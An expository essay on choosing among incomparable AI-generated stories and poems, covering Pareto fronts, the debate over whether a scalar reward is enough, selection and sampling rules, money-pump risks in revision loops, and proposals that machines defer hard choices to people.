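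The main benefit of learning several policies is that the end user makes the final decision. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with standard reinforcement learning, in which the developer chooses what to optimize. If the user's wishes change, they can switch to another policy without new training.

That is an advantage for Maya, who knows that she likes A, but it is less useful to a reader who finds A and B incomparable. The utility-based approach treats the front as a list of candidates for the best story and the user's utility function as the missing information. This fits the view that a ranking exists but the developer doesn't know it. But a reader who ranks A+ above A and leaves B unranked against both has no such utility function to discover.

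### Whether a scalar reward is enough

Researchers publicly debated scalar rewards in 2021 and 2022. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a formal reply, shows that they meant a scalar reward and quotes their claim that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Silver and colleagues regarded methods with separate objectives as solutions to special cases.

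Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, summarize the reply for readers concerned with AI safety. They recall that Richard Sutton, one of the four authors of *Reward is enough*, told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Their case against this view has several parts:

- The best compromise may be one that, like story C, no set of weights selects.
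- A nonlinear formula avoids that problem but may have to wait until the task is over. If the goal is to maximize one component while keeping another above a threshold, later events can push the second component back below it. The agent therefore gets no reward until the end, which makes learning slow.
- An agent that receives only the combined number has to learn a new policy whenever the formula changes.
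- An agent that keeps the components can explain its trade-offs, for example by reporting that one route takes a few seconds longer but halves the risk of a collision.

The point about waiting matters little for fiction, because a judge usually scores a story only when it is complete. The point about changing the formula matters more, since readers differ and their moods change.

Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also turns vectors into scalars, but the agent does this itself, after receiving the whole vector. Both sides therefore expect the agent to choose its action using a single number. They disagree about when to compute that number and how much information to keep until then, and neither position requires two outputs to be incomparable.

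Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about what the hypothesis means, it holds if and only if a person's preferences satisfy five axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights one of these, completeness, which requires every pair of experiences to be comparable. The reader who leaves A+ and B unranked violates completeness, so no scalar reward can express everything that reader wants. Maximizing a scalar reward might still lead to the choice of a story that the reader is happy to receive.

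### Six ways to choose a story

A selection step ranks two stories, A and B, if it treats one as better, and merely picks if it returns one without treating it as better. Adding A+, a slightly better version of A, helps to show which the step is doing. If it merely picks, it should stop returning A, because A+ is better, but the small improvement shouldn't change how likely it is to return B.

| Selection step | Choice among A, B and C | Choice after A+ joins | Ranks or picks? |
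|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's equal weights | A or B, which tie | A+ | Ranks |
| User's weight of 0.4 on voice | B | B | Ranks, for that user |
| Random draw from the front | Each a third of the time | A+, B or C, each a third of the time | Picks |
| Model's own sampling | In the proportions that training produced | Depends on the training | Picks, but with unequal chances |
| Menu | All three | A+, B and C | Neither, until the reader chooses |
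| Question: "Voice or plot?" | A or B | A+ or B | Ranks, for this request |

Designers often set weights without claiming that they express the right trade-off. Wang describes self-driving cars that choose a path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car performs well in test scenarios, and nobody presents the result as a defensible ethical judgment about risk. A designer might defend equal weights for voice and plot on the same practical grounds, but those weights would still rank A+ above B for every reader.

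When the user sets the weights, the ranking is meaningful only if the weights express a preference. Tom may care more about plot, while another reader may leave the slider at 0.4 only because it needs some value. The software will rank B above A in both cases. A system can also infer the weights. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies, acts on one of them and watches how a person reacts. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologizes, revises its estimate of their preferences and switches to a policy that fits the new estimate. This method requires less of the user, but it treats displeasure as evidence of a ranking.

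A random draw comes closest to choosing without ranking, although the developer still has to decide what to draw from. Suppose the front contains A, C and five slightly different versions of B, none of which dominates another. If each story gets an equal chance, a version of B will come up five times in seven. The front may also contain a lopsided story such as H, which would get the same chance as B. Restricting the weight on voice to between 30% and 70% removes H from the draw and keeps A, B and C.

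Drawing a random weighting and returning the story that scores highest is not neutral, because the scoring rule affects how often a balanced story such as C is chosen. With weighted sums, this procedure returns A half the time, B half the time and C never. With the Chebyshev rule and an ideal of 9 for both criteria, it returns A and B 37.5% of the time each and C 25% of the time.

A menu of outputs leaves the choice to the reader, as long as it is short enough to read. Three short poems are manageable, but few people will read three novels before choosing one. The developer also has to choose what goes on the menu and in what order. A model trained to write sets of different stories could supply the entries, but a reader may still be unable to rank them. Some readers will pick arbitrarily, and if the software records every selection as a preference, the next round of training will treat those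 arbitrary picks as rankings.

Answering a question takes the reader less time than choosing from a menu, because they can answer before anyone writes a story. "Voice or plot?" leaves out C, which balances the two, so a fairer question would also offer a balance. The answer may apply only to that evening, so a developer who saves it as a permanent weight has misunderstood it.

The model may also be able to avoid the choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers an agent torn between two actions, each better by one standard of value. The agent can look for more specific versions of the actions until one is best under every acceptable weighting, instead of working out how much each standard should count. In the story example, the model could keep revising A's plot until A beats B at every acceptable weight on voice. This approach suits writing because another draft is easy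 to produce, but the model may end up with only a fourth story that nobody can rank against the others.

### Choosing without finding the best

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, to which no alternative is better. The two are equivalent when every pair is ranked or tied, but they can differ when some pairs are unranked. Among A, A+ and B, no story is optimal, because neither A+ nor B is at least as good as the other, and A is worse than A+. A+ and B are both maximal, but A is not, because A+ is better.

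Sen uses Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that starves between two haystacks, to show why a maximal option is good enough. Suppose the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, which is different from being indifferent between them. Neither haystack is then optimal, but eating from either is better than starving, which is what happens if the donkey waits for an optimal option. A writing assistant would make the same mistake if it returned no story because it couldn't find the best one.

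Under maximality, an arbitrary pick can still respect human values. If those values exclude A, permit A+ or B, and don't favor either of the two, then choosing between A+ and B by coin flip violates none of them.

The distinction between choosing a story and judging it better also weakens the objection about hidden weights. In a finite group, any formula that gives a better story a higher number will return a maximal story. A developer can therefore use equal weights just to get an answer, and A+ is an acceptable one. Scoring higher than B under that formula doesn't make A+ better than B. The distinction is harder to maintain if the formula runs a million times, because everyone then gets A+ and no one gets B. A random draw fits the claim that neither story is better more closely.

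In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that flipping a coin is always permissible when people are uncertain, when a concept is vague or when the options cannot be compared. If the options are on a par, Chang argues, how they relate to each other never justifies a coin flip, but something else, such as a need to save time, still can. Wang disagrees about parity and considers an arbitrary choice between a vacation in Lisbon and one in Barcelona entirely appropriate.

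### Probabilities as a hidden ranking

A model that samples its answers may seem to pick without ranking, but its probabilities also form a scale. Turning around the formula for the ideal model under the standard training objective gives

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every output to a given prompt. We can apply the right-hand side to any trained model that gives every output some probability, even one that never had a scalar reward, such as a model trained with POLPO.

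Suppose the model writes A, A+ and B equally often before training. After training, it writes A+ 45% of the time, B 45% and A 10%. At β = 0.1, the formula gives A+ and B the same score and A a score 0.15 lower. The tie between A+ and B looks reasonable, but B also scores higher than A, a pair the critic left unranked. Different probabilities would not help, because with any three scores, every pair is either ranked or tied.

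This can reasonably be called a ranking by value. If developers trained the model perfectly on a scalar reward, the formula recovers that reward exactly, apart from the constant. Direct preference optimization depends on this. The numbers also matter in practice because they measure how much more or less often people will receive each story than before. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that a model's ranking of the stories would consist of anything else.

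However, two outputs can have different probabilities for reasons unrelated to merit. A publisher who prints 60 copies of one book and 40 of another may expect the first to have more readers without thinking it better. ROSA, which trains for several attempts at once, works in a similar way. With the same stories and readers, its best model wrote A 70% of the time for two attempts and 57% for four. If the reference model wrote both stories equally often, A's lead under the formula is two thirds smaller for four attempts than for two.

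The ranking also depends on the reference model. Suppose the trained model writes A and B equally often. If it wrote A 80% of the time before training, the formula ranks B higher, and if it wrote A 20% of the time, the formula ranks A higher. People who use the finished model would see no difference between the two cases. Ranking by the trained model's probabilities alone avoids this problem, but long stories would then usually rank below short ones, whatever their quality, because their probabilities are much lower.

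The better evidence is how the probabilities change when a story improves. With equal weights and β = 0.1, an ideal model with equal reference probabilities writes A and B equally often, but it writes A+, a slightly improved A, about 7.4 times as often as B. The slight improvement makes B less likely, as it would under a ranking. If another model wrote A+ in place of A and B's share stayed the same, its equal probabilities would only describe how it picks. A developer can't distinguish these two kinds of model from a single set of probabilities and would have to compare several slightly improved pairs.

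Sampling from a model that writes story A 51% of the time and story B 49% of the time gives both a fair chance. If the software always returns the more probable story, everyone gets A. Sorting finished drafts by their probability ratio would likewise rank them by a difference that is an accident of training.

### Revising a story into a worse one

Choosing any maximal story is safe when all the stories are available at once. It can go wrong when the choices come one after another, as when a writing assistant revises a draft. An assistant that accepts any revision that isn't worse than the current draft can replace A+ with B and then B with A. Each step is permissible, but the assistant ends up with a worse version of the story it started with, as the editor did.

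The decline can continue. If the next plot-driven rewrite scores 3.8 for voice and 8.8 for plot, and the next voice-driven one scores 8.8 and 3.8, each is unranked against the draft before it. After ten such pairs of rewrites, each pair lowering both scores by 0.2 points, the story scores 7.2 for voice and 2.2 for plot, and its average has fallen from 6.7 to 4.7. Restricting the weights to between 0.3 and 0.7 doesn't prevent this, because each rewrite is still unranked against the previous draft.

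Goodman (2021) gives an example with desserts in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Alice may find apple pie with whipped cream on a par with lemon sorbet, and lemon sorbet on a par with plain apple pie, and still prefer the pie with cream to the plain one. If she is willing to trade desserts that are on a par, she could trade the pie with cream for sorbet, then the sorbet for plain pie, and end up with a dessert she likes less than the one she started with.

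Decision theorists turn such cases into a money pump, an argument that a certain pattern of preferences lets someone drain a person's money. For example, an editing service offers to improve A into A+ for a dollar, and the writer pays because A+ is better. The service then offers to exchange A+ for B, and later B for A, for free. The writer accepts both exchanges and ends up with A again and a dollar less, ready to pay again. Supporters of complete preferences conclude that a rational person must rank or tie every pair. A fixed weighting does prevent the loss. With equal weights, the writer refuses to exchange A+ for B. With a weight of 0.3 on voice, they accept B but refuse to go back to A.

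One reply is that the writer may make these exchanges but doesn't have to, because the pairs are unranked. Someone with circular preferences, who finds each dessert better than the one before, has a reason to make every trade. The writer has no reason to make either exchange, and if they flip a coin each time, they end up with A only a quarter of the time. This is a fair defense of the writer's rationality, but it doesn't help a developer much, because an automatic revision loop may run hundreds of times.

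The assistant could also accept only revisions that are better than the current draft. It would then refuse to replace A+ with B, and each new draft would improve on the last. However, the first draft would determine the kind of story, because an assistant that started with a voice-driven story would switch to a plot-driven one only if it was better overall.

Remembering the rejected drafts solves the problem with fewer drawbacks. The assistant compares each proposal with every earlier draft and refuses any that is worse than one of them. It can still replace A+ with B, but it will not then accept A. This rule applies Broome's answer about careers to revision. Planning ahead also depends on memory. A writer who knows that both exchanges are coming can see that accepting both is worse than accepting neither, but after reaching B they have to remember the plan, because comparing only A and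 B gives them no reason to stop.

Critics can object that memory makes the choice depend on the past. A writer who began with B is allowed to accept A, but one who traded A+ for B isn't, even though both hold the same draft and receive the same offer. The objection has some weight when choosing destroys the rejected option, because the lost option has no effect on how good the remaining ones are. But the money pump works only if people permanently give up what they trade away, and a writer usually still has the earlier draft as a saved file. The second writer is therefore choosing among A+, B and A, and A isn't maximal in that group because A+ is better.

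Even with memory, the assistant could alternate between A+ and B forever without breaking the rule, so the developer also needs a limit on the number of revisions or a final pick from the saved drafts.

### Handing hard choices to people

Chang proposes building machines that recognize when options are on a par and then involve a person. Wang quotes Chang's instruction that "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". The machine settles the easy cases itself, so it doesn't ask about every decision.

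Chang thinks no further fact would settle a hard choice, so the person's role isn't to supply one. As Goodman explains the theory, the person can commit to an option by putting their will behind one of its features, which creates a new reason to choose it. A writer might commit to voice, and A would then be the better story for that writer. A person can instead drift, which means choosing an option for its merits without committing to it.

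Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang, that is trying to build such systems with simplified models. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates and the hiring committee would clarify which values matter most, which would also affect how the algorithm works in the future. The team is also developing an app for personal decisions that is meant to identify hard choices, explain the values at stake and ask the user for a commitment. The description covers plans and prototypes rather than test results.

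Goodman uses the same theory to argue for a stronger conclusion, that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices, because machine learning needs an objective that reduces success to one number, and one number cannot represent options that are on a par. Goodman's main example is fairness in a hiring algorithm. One survey lists more than 21 definitions of fairness, and researchers have shown that three common conditions generally can't all hold at once. Someone has to commit to one conception before a machine can apply it. Goodman also cites psychological evidence that people often form their preferences while choosing, in which case a machine would have no preferences to learn beforehand.

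This argument shows that a scalar objective misrepresents parity, but it doesn't show that a machine cannot act sensibly when options are on a par. A group of weightings can leave A and B unranked, and a random draw can then select one of them. The argument's only remaining claim is that a machine cannot commit.

Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. In Wang's sense, a chooser resolves a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference they did not have before. Flipping a coin produces a choice but leaves the chooser without a preference. Wang's example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. If he decided to fight after deliberating, he would have changed what mattered to him. According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI agent change its own objectives in a comparable way. Some systems adjust their reward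 functions, but within a process that people designed for their own purposes.

A language model can write a thoughtful argument for preferring A's voice to B's plot. Wang regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker, because the model isn't weighing objectives of its own. Whether or not that is right, if the model would have argued just as well for B on another attempt, its pick was arbitrary and the argument doesn't show that A is better.

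Wang accepts that machines could defer to people or pick at random, but doubts that either is always suitable. Handing over control would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car. Random choice is fast and takes few resources, but it breaks the connection between an agent's internal state and what it does, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable. Machines that resolve hard choices themselves might be easier to hold accountable, if machines can be accountable at all. But they would also change their own goals, and Wang leaves open whether that is worth the risk. He also asks why machines need to recognize hard choices, given that people have long used ordinary software that doesn't.

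### When the choice is a poem

This danger barely applies to a poem. If a reader gets an elegy but would have liked the prose poem as much, they have lost almost nothing and can ask for the other one. Goodman observes that art galleries stay open while people disagree about what art is. A writing model can likewise produce a sonnet today and a prose poem tomorrow without anyone settling which is better, whereas a hiring algorithm has to apply some definition of fairness. Even Chang's rule allows a coin flip to save the reader's time.

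Spizzirri's objection is much weaker here than in content moderation, because a random draw among poems that a reader would find acceptable has no hidden ranking and disregards no serious human value. Identifying the acceptable poems is harder, and if the draw includes H, the reader will sometimes get a bad poem.

The choice matters more when the reader can use only one poem. A family choosing an elegy to read at a funeral may want to decide between two good ones themselves, and a random pick would take that decision away from them. A poet who uses the model to draft an ending may also want to decide, because choosing between a quiet ending and a violent one is part of writing the poem and may shape what the poet writes next. In these cases, it is better for the model to offer the options or ask which the person prefers than to pick at random, even if it could predict the answer.

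A choice that makes little difference to one reader can also matter when a model writes for millions. If the software always chooses among unranked poems with the same weights, and those weights favor voice, all of its readers get voice-driven poems. Choosing at random for each reader would give different readers different kinds of poems.

Whether a random choice does little harm also depends on how the developer records it. Suppose the software draws A at random, the reader keeps it, and the developer logs this as a win for A over B. The next model trained on that log will learn to write outputs like B less often, even though the reader never saw B.
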